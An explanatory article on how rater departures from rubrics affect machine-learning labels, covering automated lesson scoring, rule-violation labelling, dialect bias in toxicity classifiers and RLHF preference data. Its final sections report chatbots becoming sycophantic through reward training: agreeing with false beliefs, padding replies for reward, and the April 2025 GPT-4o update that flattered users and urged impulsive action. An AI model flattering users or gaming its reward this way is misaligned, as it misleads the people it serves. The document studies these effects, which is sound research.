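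The lessons came from a study by the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, which filmed about 300 fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics classes in four US school districts over three years. Sixty-three raters with a background in mathematics scored the videos on the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI), a rubric with items such as the teacher's explanations and the handling of students' mistakes. They scored each item from 1 to 3 for every seven and a half minutes of a lesson, and each lesson had at least two raters. All had passed a certification exam and attended biweekly calibration meetings. Another 19 raters used a more general rubric, the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), with one rater per lesson. The two groups produced over 400,000 labels.

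Hardy trained five encoders, neural networks that convert text into numbers and predict scores from them. Each read about 12 minutes of a lesson's transcript at a time and predicted scores for all 25 MQI and CLASS items together. The transcripts did not mark who was speaking, because Hardy wanted to imitate a plain classroom microphone. For comparison, Hardy used ratings that Rose Wang and Dorottya Demszky got from ChatGPT in 2023 with three different prompts. These GPT models, now several generations old, rated four of the MQI items without training on the raters' labels.

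### Higher agreement than between people

On the quality of teachers' explanations, two human raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.27, while the best encoder's scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with a human rater's. Hardy's 2024 preprint of *All that Glitters* gives 0.42 for the encoders as a group. The encoders' correlations with human raters were higher than those between human raters on all 13 MQI items. The GPT models' correlations with human raters were close to zero, and the highest was 0.12.

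The encoders' apparent advantage over human raters mostly reflects how noisy a single human rating is, though a developer could easily describe such encoders as better than human. If raters' errors are random, a perfect model's correlation with one rater would be about √0.27, or 0.52. The encoders came fairly close to that limit, so they had learned much of what the raters had in common.

### Generalizability theory

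Hardy next examined how much of a score reflects the teacher. Generalizability theory treats each rating as a sum of separate effects and estimates how much each one contributes to the variance of the scores. Hardy's estimates for the human ratings of teachers' explanations were as follows:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between teachers | 11.7% |
| Differences between one teacher's lessons | 21.3% |
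| Differences in raters' severity | 22.0% |
| Raters' leniency toward particular teachers | 0.0% |
| Everything else, including random error | 45.0% |

The generalizability coefficient is the teachers' share of the variance divided by the total variance excluding rater severity, since a rater who is equally strict with everyone doesn't change the ranking. This gives 11.7/78, or 0.15. The dependability coefficient also counts severity as error, which gives 11.7/100, or 0.12. Rater severity accounted for almost twice as much variance as the teachers did, despite the certification and the calibration meetings.

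Across all MQI items, the coefficient was 0.114 for humans, 0.106 for encoders and 0.007 for GPT models. The encoders' advantage had disappeared overall, but the items differed greatly:

| MQI item | Correlation, two humans | Correlation, encoder and human | Generalizability, humans | Generalizability, encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Students' explanations | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
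| Handling of students' errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Imprecise mathematical language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Unclear presentation | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Multiple solution methods | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

For both kinds of explanation, the human scores showed lasting differences between teachers, but the encoders' scores showed no detectable ones. Hardy concludes that the encoders had probably picked up speech patterns that go with high ratings but aren't specific to explanations. The encoders also had no direct way to tell a teacher's explanation from a student's. The lack of differences between teachers looks like the models' own error, because a model that had fully reproduced the raters' judgments would have reproduced the differences they saw.

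Hardy calls the correlation of 0.46 "spurious", which may still be too strong. Teachers explain more in some lessons than in others, and the human scores varied more between one teacher's lessons than between teachers. An encoder's scores could correctly reflect some of the variation between a teacher's lessons without reflecting what is typical of that teacher.

When raters share a departure from the rubric, the coefficient can rise and make the ratings look more trustworthy, so a high coefficient doesn't prove validity either. Suppose every rater gives extra credit for a confident voice, which is unrelated to how well the teacher explains. A teacher's voice hardly changes between lessons, so the extra credit counts as a lasting difference between teachers. If it added 10 points to the 11.7 in the first table, the coefficient would rise from 0.15 to 21.7/88, or 0.25.

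### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Hardy then tested whether humans and models respond to the same lasting qualities in a teacher. The test takes a human's score for one lesson and a model's score for a different lesson by the same teacher, so that nothing peculiar to one lesson can produce the match. Correlations of this kind are low when the scores are unreliable, and the standard correction is

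corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × model reliability)

The reliabilities are the generalizability coefficients, which for imprecise mathematical language are 0.09 for humans and 0.15 for encoders. The square root of their product is 0.116. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.10 by 0.116 would give a corrected correlation of 0.86, so the two sets of scores would largely reflect the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.02 would give a corrected correlation of only 0.17.

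The corrected correlations between encoders and humans were high for most items, which Hardy treats as indirect evidence that both respond to similar features of teaching. The correlations were lower for unclear presentation and multiple solution methods, two items on which the encoders were far more consistent than the humans. On these items, the encoders seem to have measured something stable about each teacher that partly differed from what the raters measured. The correction can't be computed for the two kinds of explanation because the encoders' reliability was zero. The GPT models' corrected correlations stayed low, so noisy human labels can't explain their poor results.

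Such low reliabilities make the corrected correlation sensitive to chance. For the handling of students' errors, the divisor is √(0.13 × 0.10), or 0.114, so a chance change of 0.03 in the observed correlation changes the corrected one by 0.26. Hardy also warns that a corrected value of 1 doesn't mean the correlation is perfect, and may be a sign that the errors aren't random.

Human raters had a corrected correlation of 1 with one another on every item. Hardy takes this to mean that the scores of infinitely many experts would converge. But the value of 1 is largely built into the method, which divides one estimate of how well human ratings carry over between lessons by another estimate of the same thing. The encoders' high corrected correlations with the raters show that the encoders learned something the raters share, but the design can't determine whether that is sound judgment or a shortcut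 inherited from the raters.

### The hierarchical rater model

To study individual raters, Hardy used a hierarchical rater model, which has two linked parts. One estimates the true category of each lesson on each item, given the teacher's ability and the item's difficulty. The other describes how each rater misses that category. The probability that a rater gives score k when the true category is ξ is proportional to

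exp(−[k − (ξ + φ)]² / 2ψ²)

Here φ is the rater's bias, with negative values for severe raters, and ψ is the rater's inconsistency. The further a score is from the true category plus φ, the less likely the rater is to give it.

Suppose a lesson's true category is 2 on the three-point scale. A rater with no bias and ψ = 0.5 gives it a 2 about 79% of the time and otherwise gives a 1 or a 3 equally often. An equally consistent rater with φ = −0.5 gives ratings centered on 1.5, so they are equally likely to give a 1 or a 2 and almost never give a 3. The many-facet Rasch model also estimates rater severity, but it doesn't include the lesson's true category and can treat several ratings of one lesson as separate evidence about the teacher.

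The statistical model can also estimate each rater's bias separately for Black and White teachers. If a rater is fair, lessons in the same true category get the same average score for both groups, so the difference between the two biases is zero. For the GPT models, the difference averaged −0.62 on a standardized scale, meaning they scored Black teachers more harshly. They also departed more often from the score they gave most often when rating Black teachers. Hardy suggests that the models were less familiar with African-American English. The models had never been given the raters' labels, so they can't have learned this bias from those labels, but it may have come from the text on which OpenAI trained them.

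The encoders showed less bias than the human raters overall. According to Hardy, one human rater was much harsher on Black teachers than on White ones, especially on the item for unclear presentation. The encoders were at least as fair as the humans on that item. This would be expected if pooling 63 raters diluted one rater's bias, although the encoders could have learned a weaker version of it.

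The instructions for the same item, like the Texas rule for Conventions, produce doubtful labels even when raters follow them exactly. Raters have to ask what the teacher was "trying to say", which is harder if they don't know the teacher's dialect. The item also counts the time students spend confused or off task, which may reflect classroom management more than mathematics.

All the encoders were biased against Black teachers on one item, which asks whether the class develops general rules from several examples. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for this item had the top score. Hardy thinks the encoders relied on some feature of the language in those few lessons, which may not have been representative. If so, the bias came mostly from the models. But if the raters were readier to give White teachers the top score, the encoders would have inherited that bias, and there are too few examples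 to tell which happened. The human scores for this item had a generalizability of only 0.03, so they gave the encoders little reliable judgment to learn from.

All these estimates of bias depend on the true categories, which Hardy estimated from the human ratings and then held fixed while estimating the models' biases. If every human rater scored Black teachers' lessons 0.3 points too low, most of that error would end up in the estimated categories, as it does in the estimates of essay quality in the Rasch model. An encoder that had learned the same harshness would then look fair, and one that hadn't would look biased in favor of Black teachers. The finding that encoders are less biased than humans therefore applies only to biases that the raters don't all share.

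Hardy accepts this limit and writes that if raters had a particular bias on average, "the model would carry that bias". The risk is greater for CLASS, where each of the 19 raters worked alone. The encoders' correlations with the CLASS ratings averaged 0.60, higher than for most MQI items, but without a second rater nobody can tell how much of that correlation reflects individual raters' preferences.

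### Savings from adding an encoder

Schools use lesson ratings to coach and evaluate teachers, but a principal has time for only a few visits. A decision study uses the variance shares to predict how reliable the ratings would be with more visits or more raters. Averaging over five lessons divides the lesson variance by five, and averaging over five raters does the same to the variance in rater severity.

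For teachers' explanations, a single rating has a dependability of 0.12. If one rater watches five lessons, the error is 21.3/5 + 22.0 + 45.0/5, or 35.3, and dependability rises to 11.7/47.0, or 0.25. The 22.0 for rater severity is not divided by five because a strict rater stays strict in every lesson. If five raters watch one lesson each, that term is also divided by five, and dependability reaches 0.40.

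Hardy extended the method to cases where a human watches 15 minutes of a lesson and encoders process all of it. In one comparison, an administrator observing two lessons with three encoders would produce ratings as dependable as those from two administrators observing five lessons each. That would require two observations instead of ten, or 80% fewer.

In the preprint, adding encoders improved the predicted reliability on eight of the 13 items. The encoders did worse than humans on three items (both kinds of explanation and the item on general rules) and had unclear results on the other two. On five of the eight, they also did at least as well as humans on rater bias and racial fairness. Those five items cover the handling of students' errors, imprecise mathematical language, fluent mathematical language, the intellectual demand of the tasks, and links between mathematical ideas. Adding the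 GPT models would have made human ratings less reliable.

The 80% figure is a projection from variance estimates, since no principal tried the system. It also measures reliability, so an encoder that repeats a shortcut that all the raters share would still be counted as helpful. Hardy advises against using any of these models in schools yet, even with a human checking the scores.

### Later studies of automated lesson scoring

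Newer work has mostly tested general language models that read a transcript and a rubric. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score 87 observations from 38 kindergarten classrooms in Hong Kong on CLASS. GPT-5 matched human raters better on emotional support than on classroom organization or most of instructional support, though the match was relatively good on one part of instructional support, the quality of teachers' feedback. The researchers had expected the best match on instructional support, which depends heavily on language.

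GPT-5 wasn't trained on these raters' scores, so it can't have inherited their habits. But the raters watched video while GPT-5 read only transcripts, so they may disagree because GPT-5 lacked information rather than because either made an error. Fong and colleagues recommend such scoring for preliminary screening and for helping teachers reflect. It may work less well in ordinary classrooms, even for those purposes, because they chose recordings with clear sound and preferred classes with a single teacher. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) reports that some researchers now add audio and video to the transcript, which would help show whether a disagreement comes from missing information or poor judgment.

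Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, tested 16 language models on the same American lessons and added a measure that doesn't depend on raters, the teacher's value-added score. This score uses test results to estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than similar students would be expected to. For each pair of lessons, Hardy and Kim compared the model's ranking with the ranking from the expert ratings and with the ranking from the value-added scores. If there were no ties, a model that put 60% of the pairs in the same order and 40% in the opposite order would score 0.20.

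The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Their scores for different aspects of teaching were also more correlated than the experts' scores were, which resembles halo. Models that were closer to the experts were not closer to the value-added scores, and many were further from them. Combining models didn't help, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error against the value-added scores, and Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share errors because they learned from similar text. A developer who replaces human raters with several language models could therefore exchange one set of shared departures from the rubric for another that is harder to notice because the models agree even more.

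Value-added scores are noisy, and they measure gains on tests, not the quality of a particular lesson. A teacher could meet every MQI criterion in a lesson that adds little to test results, and a rating that correctly applied the rubric would look like an error. The comparison is good evidence that the models' scores don't identify the classes that learn most, but weaker evidence that the models misapplied the rubric.

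## Rule violations labelled under two different instructions

The raters in the cases so far had the right instructions and sometimes failed to follow them. Labels can also go wrong when raters follow their instructions carefully, if those instructions ask a different question from the one the model will have to answer. For example, a school that bans fried food might ask raters whether a photograph shows fried food, without mentioning the ban, and assume that their answers also show which meals break the rule.

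Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this assumption with 3,373 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They wrote four simple codes and collected 2,000 photographs or online comments for each. An item breaks a code if it has any one of three features:

| Code | Features that break it | Gap in violation rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
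| Clothing for an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 |
| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15–20 |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15–20 |
| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about traits such as race or religion; threats; obscene language | Under 8 |

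One group answered yes or no for each of three features without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. Another group read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment. Twenty people in each group labeled every item. The first method produced more violations under all four codes, by the amounts in the last column, although the two methods should logically give the same result.

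The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the individual meals but on only 3.5% of the comments. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone could produce about as many differences as the comments showed, so the evidence for comments is the average difference between the groups. The groups usually differed more on items whose features people disagreed about, with significant differences on 63% of such meals. Suppose 12 of 20 people say that a meal contains a lot of fried food, but only 8 of 20 say that it breaks the rule. A majority vote would then label the meal a violation under the first instruction and acceptable under the second.

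### Possible causes of the gap

People who judged violations knew what the judgment was for, which might have changed how they saw the features. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked a third group to label the features after giving them that context, for example that the question was whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The third group's labels still differed from the violation judgments. For meals and dogs, the added context made no significant difference. In smaller checks, whether people gave their verdict before or after marking the features didn't matter either.

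The way the researchers combined the answers could also produce a gap. If a person wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, asking about three features separately gives a 14% chance of a false violation, while asking for one overall judgment gives only one chance of error. This can't fully explain the gap, because people judging violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often.

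Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Suppose someone is 60% sure that a meal contains a lot of fried food. If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the best answer is yes. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the person should say yes only when at least 75% sure, so the best answer becomes no. The researchers didn't test this explanation, though it fits the larger gaps on doubtful items.

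Differences in layout may account for some of the gap. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. The share of labels marking hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, depending only on the order of the questions and how they were spread across screens. The gaps for clothing and comments are about this size, but the gaps for meals and dogs are much larger.

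Balagopalan and colleagues also recruited people for each version of the task in turn instead of assigning them at random, although the gap remained after they controlled for demographic differences. They chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of photographs or comments.

### Models trained on each kind of label

For each code, Balagopalan and colleagues trained neural networks on either the feature answers or the violation judgments, then tested them on new items that people had judged for violations. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and flagged more items that people considered acceptable. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, training on violation judgments instead of feature answers improved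 accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

This is a departure of procedure, because the developer introduces the error by treating answers about fried food as judgments about the rule. The people who looked for fried food may have answered carefully and agreed well with one another. More of their labels would only give a more precise answer to the same question, so the gap behaves like a shared departure, s(x) in the earlier notation, which averaging doesn't remove.

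The test favored the models trained on violation judgments, because the test labels were also violation judgments. It therefore measures how much a mismatch between training and use worsens a model's performance, and doesn't establish which labels are right. Such a mismatch doesn't always worsen performance. Kern and colleagues trained models on the labels from each of their five layouts and tested them on all five, and a model did no better on labels from its own layout.

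### Offensive-language labels and dialect

Labels can also change when people learn something about the writer. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for offensive or abusive language. It used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English, a dialect that many, but not all, Black Americans use. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

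Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not considered offensive, the first classifier classified 46% of those in African American English and 9% of those in white-aligned English as offensive. On a separate collection of tweets, its average estimated probability of offense was 39% for African American English and 19% for white-aligned English. For tweets by people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20% for Black authors and 13.5% for White authors.

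The figure of 46% probably rests on very few tweets. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) report in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* that 98% of the African American English tweets in the smaller collection were labelled toxic, compared with 80% of the others. In their own test portion, only about 13 of 502 African American English tweets were labelled non-toxic. The comparisons on separate tweets are more reliable, but Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these assume the average tweet is equally offensive in either dialect.

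The crowdworkers may not have caused the whole correlation either. The smaller collection came from a search for tweets containing terms from a hate-speech database. If those terms also occur in friendly African American English, the search would pick up many tweets in the dialect. If most of those tweets were hostile, a classifier could learn to associate the dialect with offense even from correct labels.

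To isolate the labelers' part, Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 of the tweets, with five people labeling each tweet in each of three versions of the task. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was as follows:

| Information shown with the tweet | Workers | Could offend anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Its likely dialect | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
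| The author's likely race | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The tweets were the same in every version, so the way they were collected can't explain the change. But Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the classifiers' bias better instructions would remove.

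### Later datasets and classifiers

These results are from 2019, and the classifiers were small by current standards. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, from the same year, extended the finding to five Twitter datasets. In that paper, comparing tweets that contained the same keywords usually narrowed the gap between dialects without closing it.

Halevy and colleagues found that BERT, a larger pretrained language model, still learned the bias, even with two methods meant to reduce it. They had more success when they took the tweets BERT flagged and sent those suspected to be in African American English to a second classifier. That classifier had first been trained on unlabeled tweets in the dialect. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) instead trained a classifier to detect toxicity while suppressing signs of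 the dialect. This substantially reduced false positives with little loss of accuracy, which is consistent with the idea that a model can learn raters' departures from the rubric only when its inputs predict them.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared six widely available tools on tweets, YouTube videos and two sets of spoken interviews. Most gave worse scores to text with more African American English expressions, though the effect was weaker in the interviews. One tool, trained to reduce bias, gave "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.02 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.53.

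In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English through another popular classifier. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others. Ghimire had no human toxicity labels for these tweets, so some of the gap could reflect a real difference in toxicity, and a successor to the classifier was already recommended. Most of this research also infers dialect from the text alone, which *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls "tricky and contended".

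Evidence on newer systems is less direct. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black people, among other groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, including two current models built for moderation, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language pairs, the system was worse than a native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones with similar wording. But for African American English, the paper's review relies mainly on studies from 2019 to 2022. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that some reward models changed their preference between two replies when the text was put into that dialect.

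### Deciding which labels match the rule

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the violation judgments as the target because the model is supposed to reproduce human judgments about violations. They point out that juries usually give a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact, and that US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes the reasons.

But the wording of either question can influence the answer. Labelers asked "Is this dog large?" have to choose their own standard, while those asked "Does this dog break the rule?" may be swayed by sympathy for the owner. People also consider what a rule is for. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgments about violations depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose, in line with human intuition. If the building bans all large dogs, a labeler who excuses a sleepy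 old Great Dane is departing from the rule, even if the exception is reasonable.

For some features, measurement could show which group's labels were more accurate. If the pet code set a limit of 20 kilograms, for example, researchers could weigh the dogs. Where the rule requires judgment, the people responsible for it would first have to say whether doubtful cases should count as violations, since a model can't learn a policy that nobody has chosen. They could then decide a random sample of the disputed cases, without seeing either group's labels, and explain their decisions.

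An experiment could also test for leniency by varying the consequences. Half of the labelers would be told that a violation leads to a warning, and the other half that it leads to eviction. If the second group found fewer violations in the same photographs, they would be letting the punishment affect their labels, which would depart from any rule that defines violations only by the dog's features.

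Both versions of the instructions in Sap and colleagues' experiment were slanted. One told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when minorities use them, and gave sample tweets with answers. Workers who read it may have understood the tweets better, or they may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The version without this information left a mostly White group of workers to guess how an unknown writer meant the words.

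Speakers of the dialect could help decide between these explanations by judging the tweets alongside the surrounding conversation. If dialect information lowered the ratings only of tweets that these speakers considered harmless, it would be helping workers apply the rule. If it lowered the ratings of abusive tweets just as much, it would only be making workers more lenient. Another version of the instructions could name the dialect without describing any words as harmless.

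Clearer guidelines can make raters rely less on their personal standards. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups to label the same 200 tweets. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for many raters, was 0.20 in the group that said whether they personally found each tweet hateful, 0.15 in the group that applied a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that had detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues don't consider either personal judgments or labels based on guidelines better in general. Personal judgments suit a study of what people find hateful, while a platform enforcing its own policy needs labels that follow the policy.

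### Comparing instructions on random halves

A developer can find out whether the instructions matter with a small experiment:

1. Draw a random sample of the training items and split it at random into two halves.
2. Assign labelers to the halves at random. Give one group the original training instructions and the other the question that the model will answer in use, along with the rule and any context a human decision-maker would have.
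3. Keep the layout and pay as similar as possible, then compare the average labels, both overall and for groups of items such as topics or dialects.

Suppose each half has 500 items with one label each, and the violation rates are 40% and 30%. If the labels are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is clear. But if each labeler handles 20 items, and differences in strictness create a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, the margin grows to about 10 points. So it is better to have many people label a few items each.

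Equal averages can hide differences that cancel out, for example if the training instructions make people harsher on one dialect and more lenient on another. To find such differences, the developer can have about 20 people label each item in a smaller set under each instruction, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. A second group given the training instructions would show how much an item's labels vary by chance. The same comparison works for instructions to people who compare chatbot replies. It also works for rubrics that allow several correct ratings, if the developer compares the full distribution of labels.

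If the two instructions rank items in the same order and differ only in strictness, the developer may be able to correct the model by changing the score at which it reports a violation. If they rank items differently, the model needs new labels. Zewe reports in *Study*, an MIT News article about the experiment, that the researchers hoped to explore a cheaper option: training the model on the existing labels and then fine-tuning it on a small number of violation judgments.

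## Human preferences in the training of chatbots

Chatbot developers usually ask people which of two replies is better. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs. The reward model gives each reply a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

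P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If A has a reward of 2 and B has 1.15, people should choose A about 70% of the time. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, as in the Rasch model. Training estimates the gap from labelers' choices. If they choose A 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Having labelers compare replies removes the effect of severity, which distorted OpenAI's summarization ratings, because a severe labeler who dislikes both replies still has to pick one. But if most labelers like long or confident replies, the reward model will learn to favor them.

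### OpenAI's instructions to labelers

The instructions to labelers serve as the rubric. OpenAI asks its labelers to favor replies that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply answers the question the user meant to ask and isn't "overly long or rambling". A truthful one is accurate and corrects a false premise in the question. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness matter more than helpfulness, but labelers can rate a much more helpful reply higher if it is only slightly less truthful and the stakes are low.

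OpenAI used these instructions for its final evaluations. During training it prioritized helpfulness, so a choice that was right for training could be wrong under the evaluation rubric. This resembles the mismatch between feature labels and rule violations. The training still made the model more truthful. On tasks such as summarization, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3, its base model.

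In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers trained reward models on ratings from four-fifths of the labelers and tested them on ratings from the rest. The models predicted the held-out labelers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on, so most of what they learned was common to the whole pool. This could include good judgment and shared departures from the instructions.

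### Confident replies with factual errors

Three studies from 2023 looked for such departures, using chatbots much weaker than today's. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to sound cautious in some replies and assertive in others. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 replies for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors in these shares of replies:

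| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in assertive replies than in replies of any other tone, but crowdworkers found the fewest errors in them. The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they departed from the rubric when they missed these errors. The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 replies per tone, and they acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased, but the gap for assertive replies is too large to dismiss.

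Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in a reply when researchers deliberately showed it with the wrong prompt, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The mismatch seems to have made them judge the facts more harshly, which would be a halo effect.

Another group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the replies sounded. These raters could use any criteria they liked, and good replies may sound more assertive, so the correlation isn't necessarily a departure from the rubric. But in a related experiment with 900 replies, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did. A developer who treated such ratings as if the raters had followed OpenAI's instructions would give truthfulness too little weight.

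### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare the paired replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used logistic regression to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these comparisons.

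The regression correctly predicted the chosen reply in 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also improved a reply's chances.

The regression may overstate the problem, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) accounted for whether the user's claim was valid in three preference datasets. The chosen replies were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

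Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always wrong. For each of 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers chose between a reply that persuasively agreed and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing reply higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

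The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else and couldn't look anything up, so they probably chose wrongly because they couldn't tell which reply was true, not because they felt flattered. The agreeing replies were also unusually convincing, because the researchers selected each one from 4,096 drafts.

### Length and the effect of training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced a preference for longer responses from the labels to the finished chatbot in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Only the first of their three datasets contained choices by human labelers. The second used upvotes on a website, and the third automatically generated preferences.

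| Dataset | Longer reply preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Average reply length before and after training (tokens) | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Technical questions | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| Conversations | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues compared the rewards for replies of similar length written before and after training. On general questions, nearly all of the chatbot's gain in reward came from writing longer replies.

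The human labelers chose the longer reply only slightly more often than the shorter one, so the reward model must have exaggerated their preference. It predicted their choices correctly just 61.5% of the time. Most pairs were too hard for it to learn from, and in the few easy ones the longer reply usually won. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and the model's scores, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On technical questions, balancing also removed the correlation, but accuracy stayed well above chance at 61.9%.

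Training the chatbot can then enlarge the preference further. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the usual objective, which rewards high-scoring replies but penalizes the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to

original probability × e^(βr)

where β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies are long, long and short replies are equally good, and labelers choose the long one 55.7% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23, and the share of long replies grows with β:

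| β | Long replies |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 25 | 99.7% |

The standard setting in Singhal and colleagues' experiments corresponds to a β of 25, although real training may not reach the ideal solution. A model that only scores doesn't have this effect. An essay-scoring engine with the same fault gives each long essay the same small bonus but doesn't change the essay's length.

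A biased reward doesn't always make a chatbot worse. Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with false beliefs only if the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections, where r is the reward and β is how strongly training optimizes for it. If the chatbot almost never agreed with false beliefs before training, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

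The result can also depend on how hard the developer trains. Suppose half of the replies are corrections, each with a reward of 1. The other half agree with the user; 90% of these get a reward of 0, and 10% are so charming that they get 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, and with lighter training (β = 0.5) the share of agreeing replies falls from 50% to 45%. With harder training (β = 2), it rises to 85% because the charming replies dominate. The developer could not foresee this rise from the average rewards of ordinary replies.

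The evidence from Claude 2 is mixed, which is consistent with this theory. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during its reinforcement learning. But when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies from another model, two forms decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training probably contributed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

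On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

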